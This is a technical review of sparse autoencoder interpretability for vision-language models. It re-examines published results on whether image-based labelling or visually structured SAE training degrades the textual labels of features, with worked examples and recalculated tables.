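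The runs should also match in dictionary size, training data and number of active features. Dhimoïla and colleagues follow this pattern for most settings. They trained a standard and an aligned SAE with identical hyperparameters on each of six models and reported reconstruction alongside the cross-modal measures.

Sparsity is harder to match when the new training objective changes it. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the standard SAE has 256 active features and the image-friendly one has between 180 and 215. Pach and colleagues found that monosemanticity rises as fewer features are active, so part of the improvement could come from greater sparsity. Training a third SAE with the standard objective and about 200 active features would separate the effect of sparsity from that of the new objective.

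Comparing methods at one level of sparsity may still not be enough. Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison with 16, 32 and 64 active features and reported the spread of the results. With 16, their matched dictionaries scored more than twice as high on retrieval as the strongest rival. With 64, the gap narrowed, partly because their own scores fell. They also reported finding captions for images separately from finding images for captions, which is useful because a method can do well in one direction and badly in the other.

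Finally, experiments should vary the strength of the visual objective. Liao and colleagues switch each of their two penalties on or off but keep the strengths fixed at 0.1 and 0.01. They do plot a full curve for the weight their clustering gives to the distance between patches, in which spatial continuity improves as semantic grouping gets worse. A similar curve for the penalties would show whether a weaker penalty could keep most of the gain in visual interpretability while reducing textual interpretability less.

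### Two axes or one score

The next table shows the invented dictionary at four strengths of a visual objective. Strengths 0 and 1 are the "before" and "after" of the first example. The harmonic mean of V visual and T textual labels is 2VT / (V + T).

| Strength | Passing visual | Passing textual | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 560 | 340 | 198 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 558 | 349 | 224 |
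| 1 | 150 | 492 | 321 | 230 |
| 2 | 180 | 380 | 280 | 244 |

A plot with visual labels on the horizontal axis and textual labels on the vertical axis would show each strength of the objective as a point. Between strengths 0 and 0.5, the point moves almost straight to the right, gaining 20 visual labels and losing only two textual ones. It then drops steeply, as raising the strength to 1 adds 10 visual labels but removes 66 textual ones. Error bars from several seeds would show which of these changes are larger than the variation between seeds.

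The harmonic mean leads to the opposite choice because it is highest at strength 2, where almost a third of the passing textual labels have been lost. People often use a harmonic mean because it is lower when the two sides are unbalanced, but here the visual side starts much lower, so almost any visual gain raises the score. At strength 0, one extra visual label raises it as much as about 22 extra textual labels would.

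The ordinary mean does better on this table, but it can also hide a loss. A setting with 240 visual and 450 textual labels would have a mean of 345, slightly above the original 340, despite losing 110 textual labels. Averaging pass rates is even worse, because it ignores coverage. In the first example, the mean of the two pass rates rises from 55% to 71%, and their harmonic mean from 44% to 69%.

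Yan and colleagues average their two coherence measures in their main results and give the separate scores only in an appendix. Readers who see only the averages cannot tell when one measure rises and the other falls.

Rajaram and colleagues faced a related problem when they steered LLaVA-NeXT towards a different object. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how far the answer had moved towards that object and how coherent it was, then plotted one rating against the other for several steering strengths. An empty answer would get the lowest coherence score but a neutral steering score, so averaging the two could make it look better than it is.

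A single score is still reasonable when someone has to choose one dictionary and can say how much weight each kind of label should get. A limit is often easier to justify than a weight. For example, one could choose the dictionary with the most visual labels among those that lose at most 10 textual labels. In the table, that is the dictionary at strength 0.5.

### Published joint measures

No standard benchmark seems to cover visual and textual labels together, but several studies measure both sides in some form. The newest, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), introduces MOSAIC, an SAE method for tracing a model's predictions back to its training examples. The next table lists what each study reports.

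| Study | Visual side | Textual side | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Human judgement of images | Human judgement of texts | Whether the descriptions match |
| Yan and colleagues | Coherence of images | Coherence of texts | Whether features are most coherent in their assigned modality |
| Liao and colleagues | Share of visual features, coherence of images | Share of textual features, coherence of texts | Share of multimodal features, agreement of labels |
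| Lanza and colleagues | Number of features, rank of labels | Number of features, detection and fuzzing | Number of features with similar labels |
| Yao and colleagues | Size, continuity and coherence of active regions | No separate score | Balance between modalities, grounding |

None of these studies reports labels that passed testing for both modalities before and after a change. Lanza and colleagues come closest, but they have no earlier set of textual labels for comparison. Liao and colleagues cover both dictionaries and both modalities, but they measure the coherence of the examples and the agreement of the labels without testing the labels on new examples.

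Yan and colleagues' separate scores for images and text show that DeCLIP, a variant of CLIP that also learns from image–image and text–text pairs, has less coherent features for text than CLIP, even though it separates the modalities more clearly. Yan and colleagues' fidelity measure could have hidden this loss, because textual fidelity is a difference between two groups of features and rises if the image-dominant features get worse at text.

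Conclusions about MOSAIC depend heavily on which measures are compared. The method adds a region penalty, adapted from Liao and colleagues, and an objective that matches phrases to image regions. Yao and colleagues tested these two additions separately on Qwen3-VL, using photographs taken by blind people. Footprint is the fraction of patches on which a feature is active. Balance is higher when images and text share features more evenly. Grounding measures how well a feature's visual and textual meanings correspond.

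| Training | Footprint | Balance | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.312 | 22.5 | 0.048 |
| Region penalty only | 0.120 | 5.5 | 0.012 |
| Phrase matching only | 0.359 | 15.7 | 0.039 |
| Full method | 0.083 | 26.7 | 0.084 |

The region penalty concentrates features on much smaller areas, but it also cuts balance and grounding by about three quarters, which footprint alone would not show. The full method improves all three measures. Without a separate score for text, however, a fall in balance could mean either that textual features disappeared or that images and text stopped sharing features.

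Yao and colleagues also report how many features their coherence score covers, which few studies do. The score includes only features whose footprint meets a 25% threshold. With Gemma 4 on the same photographs, the score rose from 0.0130 to 0.0233, and its coverage rose from 5% to 96% of active features. The two scores are therefore averages over very different fractions of their dictionaries, and the improvement is larger than the scores alone suggest.

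## Does better visual labelling of a fixed dictionary harm the textual labels?

Better visual labelling can harm the textual labels only if the explainer also sees images when it writes them. Lanza and colleagues showed the explainer images at this step as part of a larger change to how features are labelled. They report much better visual labels and good textual ones, but they had no earlier textual labels for the same features to compare against, so they could not have detected a decline.

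### Text with the images, images with the text

Lanza and colleagues analysed the first 5,000 features, or 3.8%, of the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues trained on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They give the SAE's layer as 24, while Zhang and colleagues give it as 25, presumably because one team counts from zero. The examples came from the first 15% of the LLaVA-NeXT training data, which pairs pictures with questions and answers.

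The explainer, LLaVA-72B, received separate prompts for the visual and textual labels. The visual prompt included the masked images along with the question and answer, which the explainer could consider "marginally" to support or refine what the highlighted patches showed. The textual prompt included the marked passages along with the unmasked images, which the explainer was told to leave out of its analysis but could consult "if absolutely necessary".

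An explainer that followed the textual prompt would write almost the same label with or without the pictures, so the pictures could do little to harm or improve the labels. The printed examples are consistent with this. One feature activates on "black" and "and" in answers about old photographs, and its label is "Black and white photography". The answers mention photography, so the explainer could have written this label without a picture.

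The dataset also makes harm less likely, because each passage describes the picture it is paired with. Misleading images are a bigger problem for features that respond to particular wording, because a picture shows the topic of a sentence but not how it is phrased.

Of the 5,000 features, the team classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The other 2,107 had no label.

### The top-n test

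A visual label passes this test if CLIP or ALIGN ranks it among the top n labels for its own feature's images, with n between 1 and 5. Here is an invented example with three features:

| Images from | "Kayak" | "River" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak feature | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| River feature | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Dog feature | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The label "kayak" ranks second on its own images, so it fails when n is 1 but passes when n is 2. The other two labels pass at both settings. Lanza and colleagues use values of n above 1 because several features can have similar labels.

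The test rewards labels that are distinctive as well as accurate. If ten features share the label "text on a sign", the labels tie on all ten features' images, so only about one in ten would rank first even if all are correct. A pipeline that writes more labels will usually have more of these ties.

The next table shows the share of visual labels that passed. The older pipeline, from Zhang and colleagues, uses black masks and no text.

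| Own label ranks in the top | CLIP, older | CLIP, newer | ALIGN, older | ALIGN, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 45% | 13% | 47% |
| 2 | 22% | 61% | 20% | 65% |
| 3 | 26% | 69% | 24% | 69% |
| 4 | 29% | 75% | 26% | 74% |
| 5 | 31% | 79% | 27% | 80% |
| Mean | 24.6% | 65.8% | 22.0% | 67.0% |

The paper's headline improvements of 41% and 45% are percentage-point differences between these means. The pass rate is 2.7 times as high with CLIP and 3.0 times as high with ALIGN. The paper also calls this a gain in cosine similarity, but the table reports how many labels rank high enough. In the invented example, raising the kayak label's similarity from 0.29 to 0.32 would move it from second place to first.

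### Better labels or fewer hard features

The number of passing labels rises much less than the pass rate because the newer pipeline labels far fewer features. With CLIP as the judge, the number rises by 30% for first place and 10% for the top five. With ALIGN, it rises from 181 to 283 for first place and from 376 to 482 for the top five. Neither calculation is in the paper.

These counts still favour the newer pipeline, because its labels have fewer competitors. The top five of 1,391 labels are the top 0.36%, which is close to the top two of 602, or 0.33%. Comparing the pipelines at these two settings makes the test about equally strict:

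| | Older, top 5 of 1,391 | Newer, top 2 of 602 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, CLIP | 31% | 61% |
| Passing labels, CLIP | 431 | 367 |
| Pass rate, ALIGN | 27% | 65% |
| Passing labels, ALIGN | 376 | 391 |

The pass rate still doubles, but the number of passing labels falls by 15% with CLIP and rises by 4% with ALIGN. If the newer pipeline has 719 visual labels, the most its published counts allow, 439 pass with CLIP and 467 with ALIGN. So the number of good visual labels stays within about a fifth of what it was before.

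The clearest benefit of the new labelling is that it produces fewer bad labels. The number that fail the top-five test with CLIP drops from about 960 to 126. Most of the old labels failed and most of the new ones pass, which is a large improvement for someone browsing the dictionary.

But it leaves open whether the added text helped the explainer write better labels or made it decline to label more features. At least 672 features that had a visual label under the older pipeline have none under the newer one. If the explainer had kept 602 of the old labels unchanged, including all 431 that passed the top-five test, the pass rate would have been 431/602, or 72%, not far below the reported 79%. The same calculation for first place gives 35%, compared with the reported 45%.

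No explainer filters this perfectly, so better wording probably explains part of the gain. Comparing the two pipelines on the features both labelled would show how much.

The images may also differ. Zhang and colleagues drew their examples from 46,684 images in several datasets, while 15% of the LLaVA-NeXT data is about 117,000 samples. Lanza and colleagues don't state whether they reran the older pipeline on their own samples. If they used labels from the original run, some of the difference could come from having more images to choose from.

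### Category scores that barely move

A second test repeats an evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. A model sorts each label into one of six categories, and CLIP and ALIGN then compare the feature's images with the category's name.

| Category | CLIP, older | CLIP, newer | ALIGN, older | ALIGN, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 18.84 | 26.58 | 16.84 | 16.94 |
| Object | 40.65 | 39.02 | 16.69 | 16.73 |
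| Part | 23.24 | 20.93 | 16.69 | 16.66 |
| Material | 5.36 | 4.98 | 16.59 | 16.57 |
| Texture | 4.69 | 9.61 | 16.69 | 16.86 |
| Colour | 32.27 | 25.76 | 16.82 | 16.69 |
| Average, as printed | 20.84 | 21.98 | 16.72 | 16.74 |

The CLIP scores rise for scenes and textures but fall for the other four categories, most for colours. The printed average for the newer pipeline seems wrong, because its six CLIP scores average 21.15. That would make the gain 0.31 points instead of 1.14.

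The ALIGN scores contain almost no information. They are all within 0.3 of 16.67, the score a judge would give if it divided 100 points of confidence equally among the six categories.

Even the CLIP scores are only weakly related to label quality. If a feature responds to red things, a correct label of "red" and a wrong label of "blue" both belong to the colour category, so they get the same score. The flat result is therefore poor evidence against the gains in the top-n test, though it doesn't support them either.

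### Context that survives the blur

The top-n test reuses the five images from which the explainer wrote the label, with the inactive patches blurred. A blurred river is still a broad band of blue, so the surroundings can affect how CLIP and ALIGN rank the labels.

This favours the newer pipeline. Its explainer is given a question and answer about the whole picture, so its labels can include things outside the active patches, which were all the older explainer was given. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a branch feature whose strongest images often include birds. If the accompanying questions were about the birds, the newer explainer might label the feature "bird on a branch". That label would probably fit the blurred pictures better than "branches", so the test would count a context error as an improvement.

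Ferrando and colleagues made a useful comparison, although the context they added was visual. They labelled the same features once from masked images and once from whole images with a heatmap, then scored the labels on separate test images. For the CLIP score, they masked the test images so that the score depended mainly on the active region. The next table gives the results for labels written from example images alone.

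| | Gemma 3, masks | Gemma 3, heatmaps | InternVL3, masks | InternVL3, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with active region | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.201 |
| CLIP score | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.187 |
| Activation on images generated from the label | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.187 | 0.183 |

Showing the explainer more context lowered the overlap and the CLIP score for both models. Activation on generated images rose for Gemma 3 and hardly changed for InternVL3. The differences are small, but they suggest that context can make a label better at describing typical pictures and worse at describing the part of a picture that activates the feature.

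Question-and-answer text could have the same mixed effect, and a test on blurred images would mostly detect the benefit. A stricter test would use new images and replace the inactive patches with patches from unrelated pictures. Labels that included the context would then lose their advantage.

### What the textual scores are compared with

Lanza and colleagues used detection and fuzzing, with the text-only model Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, to check whether images had biased the textual labels. The next table compares their average scores over five runs with scores for SAEs from two language models.

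| Model that the SAE interprets | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The scores for LLaVA-NeXT lie between the other two, and the paper concludes that textual quality remains high. That describes the scores fairly, and they make a collapse of the textual labels unlikely. But the comparison is between different models with different features, so it can't isolate the effect of showing images to the explainer. If the same LLaVA-NeXT features would have scored 0.82 in detection without images, then the images lowered the score by four points, whereas if they would have scored 0.75, the images helped. The table would be the same in either case.

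The labelling methods differ as well. The comparison scores appear to come from Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both tests. Their main set-up used a text-only explainer that read 40 short passages of web text per feature, whereas LLaVA-72B read five passages about pictures.

Paulo and colleagues also found that labels written only from the strongest examples did worse on both tests than labels written from the whole activation range. The textual labels for LLaVA-NeXT come from the five strongest passages, so they could have the same weakness. Whether that weakness affects the scores depends on which passages the judge received. When Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods, they used 100 activating passages, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 100 inactive ones.

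Lanza and colleagues say they sampled their test sentences randomly, but they don't report what share activated the feature. If the scores are accuracies, they are hard to interpret without that share. A judge that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time if half the sentences activated the feature, but 80% of the time if only a fifth did, which would beat the reported detection score of 0.78. The sets were probably more balanced than that, since the team followed the protocol of Paulo and colleagues.

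The method section also describes the top-n test for textual labels, using the activating passages instead of images, but the published results cover only visual labels.

### Small gaps and unstable scores

Even a perfectly matched test would be very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by changing one step of the labelling and scoring process at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer or the wording of the label.

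Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of SAE did, for both models and all four tests. For detection on Apertus-8B, the collection of texts alone accounted for 50% of the variation, compared with 11% for the type of SAE. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the texts.

That range of 0.033 is slightly larger than the detection gap between LLaVA-NeXT and either of the other models. The two studies may calculate detection scores differently, so the two are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between studies that used different texts is almost no evidence of whether images helped or harmed.

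Van der Ben and colleagues also used the intraclass correlation to check whether individual features kept their scores. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
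|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples drawn | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

A test comparing labels written with and without images would therefore need to use the same activating examples for both. Detection then seems stable enough to compare the two versions feature by feature, but fuzzing does not, because rewording a label is enough to change which features score well.

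Fuzzing is still worth keeping, though. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels, and the ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Fuzzing scores may therefore be closer to people's judgement of labels on average, even if they are unreliable for a single feature. Averaging them over several runs and many features would be a reasonable compromise.

### Counts that depend on the threshold and the dataset

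The similarity threshold that Lanza and colleagues use strongly affects how many features they count as multimodal, but it can't make a label better or worse.

The 0.8 threshold is hard to justify from the published counts alone. At 0.7, 90% of the 249 features in the analysis qualify, which could mean that most pairs of labels agree or that CLIP and ALIGN give high similarities to almost any two short phrases. Measuring the similarity of randomly paired labels would distinguish the two.

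When the labels don't agree, the team assigns the feature to the modality whose label better fits its examples. This rule may favour text, because the modality gap usually makes the cosine similarity between an image and a matching text much lower than that between two related texts. If the rule compares raw similarities, the textual label will nearly always win, even when the visual label is just as accurate. Up to 117 features, about 5% of the textual column, could be there for this reason.

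Repeating the labelling on the first 1,000 features with COCO images gave lower counts for all three kinds of feature. The table that should show how similar the labels are across the two datasets instead repeats the feature counts from the main table, so there is no published figure for how many features kept the same label.

The repeat also reveals an unexplained gap in the main results. Of the first 1,000 features, 639 (64%) are textual, compared with 1,652 (41%) of the other 4,000. The order of features in an SAE is normally arbitrary, and a gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The share of visual features is similar in both groups, at 8.5% and 9.6%. Perhaps the settings for the textual labels differed between the two runs. Until someone explains the gap, it would be risky to use the textual count to estimate how many of the other 126,000 features are textual.

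### Labels and generated text

Lanza and colleagues also steered one textual, one visual and one multimodal feature. They set each feature's activation to 60, nearly 20 times the average, and asked LLaVA-NeXT for a story about a person, with and without a picture. Steering generally changed the story more when there was a picture, and the multimodal feature seemed to have the greatest effect.

The team used only one feature of each kind, so the result could reflect the particular features chosen. It also does not show whether the images harmed the textual labels, because the team did not compare how well different labels for the same feature predicted the story.

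### Other uses of context from the other modality

A few other studies give an explainer information from outside the modality that activates the feature, but none appears to test textual labels with and without images. Wesp and colleagues supply the body part and patient details along with medical scans, but score only the visual labels.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replaces the images with text. A captioning model describes patches of each image, and a language model writes the feature's label from the captions. The paper acknowledges that captioning may discard visual information and that most of the resulting terms are rather generic. A low score may therefore result from the captions rather than the feature. Text that accompanies an image can also leave out the relevant visual detail. For example, a question about what a kayaker should wear doesn't help label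 a feature for ripples on water.

The missing comparison would take little compute. Lanza and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two processors for their whole pipeline, and the new experiment would only have to repeat the textual prompt without images and score the labels again. Until someone runs it, a cautious user could add text to the visual prompt and keep images out of the textual one.

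## Does training a dictionary for visual coherence harm its textual features?

Training a dictionary to suit images changes its features, so it can affect how they respond to text even if the new objective applies only to images. The most detailed evidence comes from the structured SAE that Liao and colleagues trained on the generative model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with two extra penalties that apply only to image patches. Among features with both a visual and a textual label, the texts that activated each one became more alike. But the share of features with any textual label fell at all four layers they tested.

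### Why ordinary training leaves visual features scattered

A standard SAE reconstructs each patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches along with their feature activations leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore gives no advantage to a feature that covers a whole dog over one that covers scattered pieces of it. Yet the layout carries information. In the image encoder DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

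Liao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature for a park bench that is also active on the grass around it. To address this, they divide each image into regions and penalise features whose activations don't follow the region boundaries.

### Grouping patches by attention and distance

The regions come from the vision-language model's own attention, which measures how much each patch draws on every other patch. The grouping works as follows:

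1. Average the attention between each pair of patches over all layers and add the two directions together. Rescale the result so that strongly linked patches have a distance near 0 and weakly linked ones a distance near 1.
2. Count the rows and columns between the two patches, rescale this grid distance to the same range and raise it to the power 0.02.
3. Multiply the two distances.
4. Merge the closest patches and groups until 20 regions remain.

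Because the exponent is small, position has only a slight effect. If two patches have an attention distance of 0.40, their combined distance is 0.38 when they are close together (a grid distance of 0.05) and 0.40 when they are as far apart as possible. Without this adjustment, many regions included stray patches from elsewhere in the image.

### The exclusive and group penalties

The penalties depend on whether a feature is active on a patch, but not on how strongly. For each region and feature, the calculation starts with

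s = √(number of patches in the region on which the feature is active)

The two penalties are then

exclusive penalty = (1/N) × sum over features of (sum of s over regions)²

group penalty = (1/G) × sum over regions of (sum of s over features)

where N is the number of features, here 114,688, and G is the number of regions. The training loss is the usual SAE loss plus 0.1 times the exclusive penalty and 0.01 times the group penalty.

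Suppose an image has a dog region and a grass region, with four patches each. If feature A covers the dog and feature B covers the grass, the values of s form this matrix:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 |

Before dividing by N or G, the exclusive penalty is 2² + 2² = 8 and the group penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. If each feature instead covers half the dog and half the grass, all four entries become √2, or 1.41. The exclusive penalty then rises to 2.83² + 2.83² = 16, and the group penalty rises to 4 × 1.41 = 5.7. The next table compares these arrangements with two others.

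| Arrangement | Exclusive penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature on all eight patches | 16 | 4 |
| One feature per region | 8 | 4 |
| Two features, each on half of both regions | 16 | 5.7 |
| A different feature on every patch | 8 | 8 |

Both penalties are at their lowest only when each region has one feature of its own. The exclusive penalty is just as low when every patch has its own feature, and the group penalty is just as low when a single feature covers the whole image.

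Liao and colleagues ran an ablation that switched each penalty on and off, and the results fit this arithmetic. Region overlap is the highest IoU between a feature's active patches and any region. Consistency measures how much patches in the same region activate the same features.

| Penalties used | Region overlap | Consistency within regions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
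| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty produces all of the gain in overlap, but on its own it cuts consistency by 60%. Adding the group penalty restores much of the consistency, though the full method is still less consistent than the standard SAE. The ablation has no textual measures, so it can't show which penalty affects textual features.

### The case for a benefit to text

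For features with both labels, the structured SAE has better published averages than the standard SAE at every layer. Each cell in the next table gives the standard SAE's result, then the structured SAE's.

| Layer | Visual monosemanticity | Textual monosemanticity | Labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.510 → 0.546 | 0.872 → 0.896 | 29.4% → 33.7% |
| 10 | 0.501 → 0.534 | 0.868 → 0.903 | 32.7% → 36.6% |
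| 15 | 0.492 → 0.518 | 0.869 → 0.881 | 32.2% → 34.8% |
| 20 | 0.490 → 0.501 | 0.862 → 0.875 | 30.8% → 31.9% |

Explained variance stayed above 0.99.

Liao and colleagues argue that the textual gain comes from the shared dictionary. If a feature activates on both an object and its background in images, its activating texts may be mixed too, so making the images more coherent should also make the texts more coherent. Suppose the bench feature activates on pictures of benches and grass, and on the words "bench" and "park". To stop it activating on grass, training has to change its encoder weights. If the model represents "park" similarly to grass, this change also stops the feature activating on "park", leaving only texts about benches.

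The same change could remove the textual label altogether. If the word "bench" only just activated the feature before, the new weights could push that activation below the Top-K cutoff. The feature would then be purely visual and drop out of the averages in the table. The mechanism is plausible, but it could produce either cleaner textual features or fewer of them.

### The textual labels that disappear

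The results look less favourable when every feature with a textual label is counted. The next table combines the paper's published shares and averages in a way that the paper does not. The percentages are shares of all features with at least one label. The monosemanticity scores cover every feature with a label in that modality, including features with both labels.

| Layer | Has a textual label | Has two labels that agree | Visual monosemanticity | Textual monosemanticity |
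|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.2% → 73.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% | 0.507 → 0.538 | 0.872 → 0.895 |
| 10 | 81.5% → 49.8% | 25.2% → 17.6% | 0.498 → 0.489 | 0.868 → 0.903 |
| 15 | 72.8% → 41.9% | 21.9% → 14.1% | 0.488 → 0.473 | 0.869 → 0.882 |
| 20 | 72.8% → 57.7% | 20.2% → 17.5% | 0.484 → 0.481 | 0.863 → 0.876 |

In the standard SAE at layer 15, for example, 68.1% of features have both a visual and a textual label and 4.7% have only a textual one, so 72.8% have a textual label. The two labels agree for 32.2% of the features that have both, which works out to 21.9% of all features.

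The best evidence for a benefit comes from layer 5, where fewer features have a textual label but more have two labels that agree, and both averages rise. At the other three layers, the share with agreeing labels falls. Features with only a textual label become rarer at all four layers, by 61% to 68%.

More surprisingly, visual monosemanticity falls slightly at layers 10, 15 and 20, although the penalties were meant to make visual features more coherent. The published gains cover only features with both labels. At layer 15, the share of features with only a visual label rose from 27.2% to 58.1%, and their average monosemanticity fell from 0.479 to 0.441. Some features may have moved from one group to the other, but that alone cannot lower the combined average, so the visual examples must also have become slightly less alike overall by this measure.

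### Shares and counts

These percentages could fall even if the number of textual labels stayed the same, because the structured SAE might have more labelled visual features. Liao and colleagues do not report how many features have labels.

For this explanation to hold at layer 15, the total number of labelled features would have to grow by 74% to keep the number of textual labels the same (the ratio of the textual shares is 72.8/41.9, or 1.74). The required increase is 12% at layer 5, 64% at layer 10 and 26% at layer 20. An increase of 74% would be impossible if the standard SAE already had more than about 66,000 labelled features, because the whole dictionary has 114,688.

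Increases of this kind can happen when a standard SAE has many dead features. With Gemma 4 on questions about images, for example, a standard SAE had 5,759 dead features out of 8,192, while the full MOSAIC method of Yao and colleagues left 184. But that method includes a term designed to keep more of the dictionary in use. The region penalties were not designed to do this, so a 12% increase seems possible but a 74% increase seems unlikely. At layers 10 and 15, the structured SAE has probably lost textual labels.

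### Cleaner features or a different selection

If textual labels did disappear, the rise in average textual monosemanticity could mean that the features that kept their labels became cleaner, or that the muddled ones lost theirs.

One way to weigh the explanations is to assume selection accounts for the whole rise. If the total number of labelled features stayed the same and no surviving feature changed, the averages determine how coherent the lost features must have been. The paper doesn't include this calculation either.

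| Layer | Average of features that kept a textual label | Average needed for those that lost it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.882 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.876 | 0.81 |

At layer 15, selection could easily explain the result, because the features that lost their textual label would need to be only slightly less coherent than the others. At layer 5, relatively few features lost their label, so they would need to average 0.67, far below the rest, for selection to explain the result. Some real improvement seems likely there. Layers 10 and 20 are harder to judge without knowing how widely the scores vary.

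Selection could do harm, because many of the lost textual labels seem to have matched the visual ones rather than being muddled. At layer 15, the share of features with both labels falls by 27.7 percentage points, and the share whose labels agree falls by 7.9. On the same assumption about totals, at least 28% of the features that lost a label had labels that agreed, not much below the 32.2% for all features with both labels in the standard SAE. The figure would be higher if training also brought some of the surviving labels into agreement.

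Any score above zero counts as agreement, which is a loose standard. Under the team's scoring prompt, "chihuahua" and "malamute" get 0.5. Mismatches also remain after the structured training, and one feature has the textual label "pomeranian dog" but the visual label "urban skyline with text elements".

### Differences that could affect the scores

The structured SAE uses 180 to 215 active features, compared with 256 for the standard one, and this greater sparsity alone may account for some of the gain in monosemanticity. It might also explain some of the lost labels, because a feature that activates less often has fewer examples to base a label on.

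The visual overlap score has a different problem, because it uses the same regions as the penalties. The exclusive penalty directly discourages features from spreading across regions, so the rise from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15 mainly shows that the training worked as intended. Regions drawn by people would test whether the features also fit real objects better. The labelling pipeline also uses the regions to choose example images, but it does so for both dictionaries.

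Monosemanticity can also change because a feature covers a larger or smaller area. Yao and colleagues found that the raw score depends strongly on the size of the active region, and they correct for this by subtracting the score of a random set of patches of the same size from the same images. Liao and colleagues do not make this correction, so the small increases and decreases in visual monosemanticity may partly reflect changes in region size.

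The textual side has fewer checks. The paper describes its explained variance as the reconstruction quality of image patches and gives no separate figure for text. Even an overall figure could stay above 0.99 while unexplained variance doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%. All the text used for training and labelling comes from the same one-sentence captions, so the results may not hold for questions, arguments or code, where visual penalties might do more harm.

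### A second test of the region penalty

Yao and colleagues tested a similar region penalty on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, as part of their MOSAIC method. They changed the formula so that it doesn't penalise large regions more than small ones. In the original formula, a feature that fills a 100-patch sky has s = √100 = 10, while one that fills a four-patch cup has s = √4 = 2. Their version uses the square root of the share of the region's patches that are active, so both features have a value of 1.

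The penalty alone reduced the proportion of balanced features from 22.5% to 5.5%. A feature counts as balanced if images supply between 35% and 65% of its activation, after adjusting for the number of patches and text tokens. This proportion is calculated directly from the activations, so a poor explainer or an odd prompt can't have caused the drop.

Here the shares can also be converted to counts. The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 74 were dead before the penalty and 49 after it. The number of balanced features fell from about 1,830 to about 450, so an increase in live visual features cannot explain the drop in their share. This makes it more likely that the similar fall in Qwen2.5-VL was also real.

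But an unbalanced feature can still have a textual label. In the dictionary trained with the full MOSAIC method, 7,599 of the 8,192 features are active in both modalities, even though only about a quarter are balanced. The drop after the region penalty is strong evidence that features became more specialised, but weaker evidence that they lost their textual meaning.

The penalty also lowered size-corrected visual monosemanticity, from 0.0139 to 0.0049. This matches the direction of the combined averages for Qwen2.5-VL at layers 10 to 20. However, the score includes only features with small active regions. The penalty makes regions smaller, so more features probably qualified with it, and the two averages may cover quite different sets of features.

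### Adding text to the training objective

The full MOSAIC method combines the region penalty with an objective that links phrases to regions. For each phrase, it finds the region that the model's attention connects to the phrase most strongly. Training then makes the phrase's feature activations more similar to that region's than to those of the other regions in the same image.

Suppose the phrase is "cough medicine" and the image has regions for a bottle, a hand and a table, whose scaled similarities to the phrase are 2, 1 and 0. The objective converts these into a probability for the bottle of e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67, which gives a loss of −log 0.67 = 0.41. Raising the bottle's similarity to 3 raises the probability to 0.84 and cuts the loss to 0.17. The dictionary can raise this similarity most easily by activating the same features on the phrase and the bottle.

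With both parts, the share of balanced features was higher than with the standard SAE. It also rose in the five other combinations of model and dataset, though by widely varying amounts. The share rose from 12.0% to 13.2% for Qwen on questions about images, and from 7.3% to 38.7% for Gemma on chest X-rays. Part of the gain follows directly from the objective, which penalises features for responding mostly to one modality.

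Grounding is more independent evidence, because it tests whether a feature's image activations help the model predict the word most associated with that feature. Suppose removing all image information raises the model's loss on the word "bottle" from 1.0 to 3.0. Switching off the "bottle" feature on its own patches raises the loss to 1.2, which is 10% of the full effect. Switching off a control feature that covers a similar number of patches raises it to 1.1, or 5%. The grounding score is the difference, 0.05.

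On this test, the region penalty alone scored well below the standard SAE and phrase matching alone also scored lower, but the full method scored well above it. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the combination. This suggests that visual training need not weaken the link to text if the objective also includes text. However, the scores cover only one model and one dataset, and Yao and colleagues did not label or score the textual features separately.

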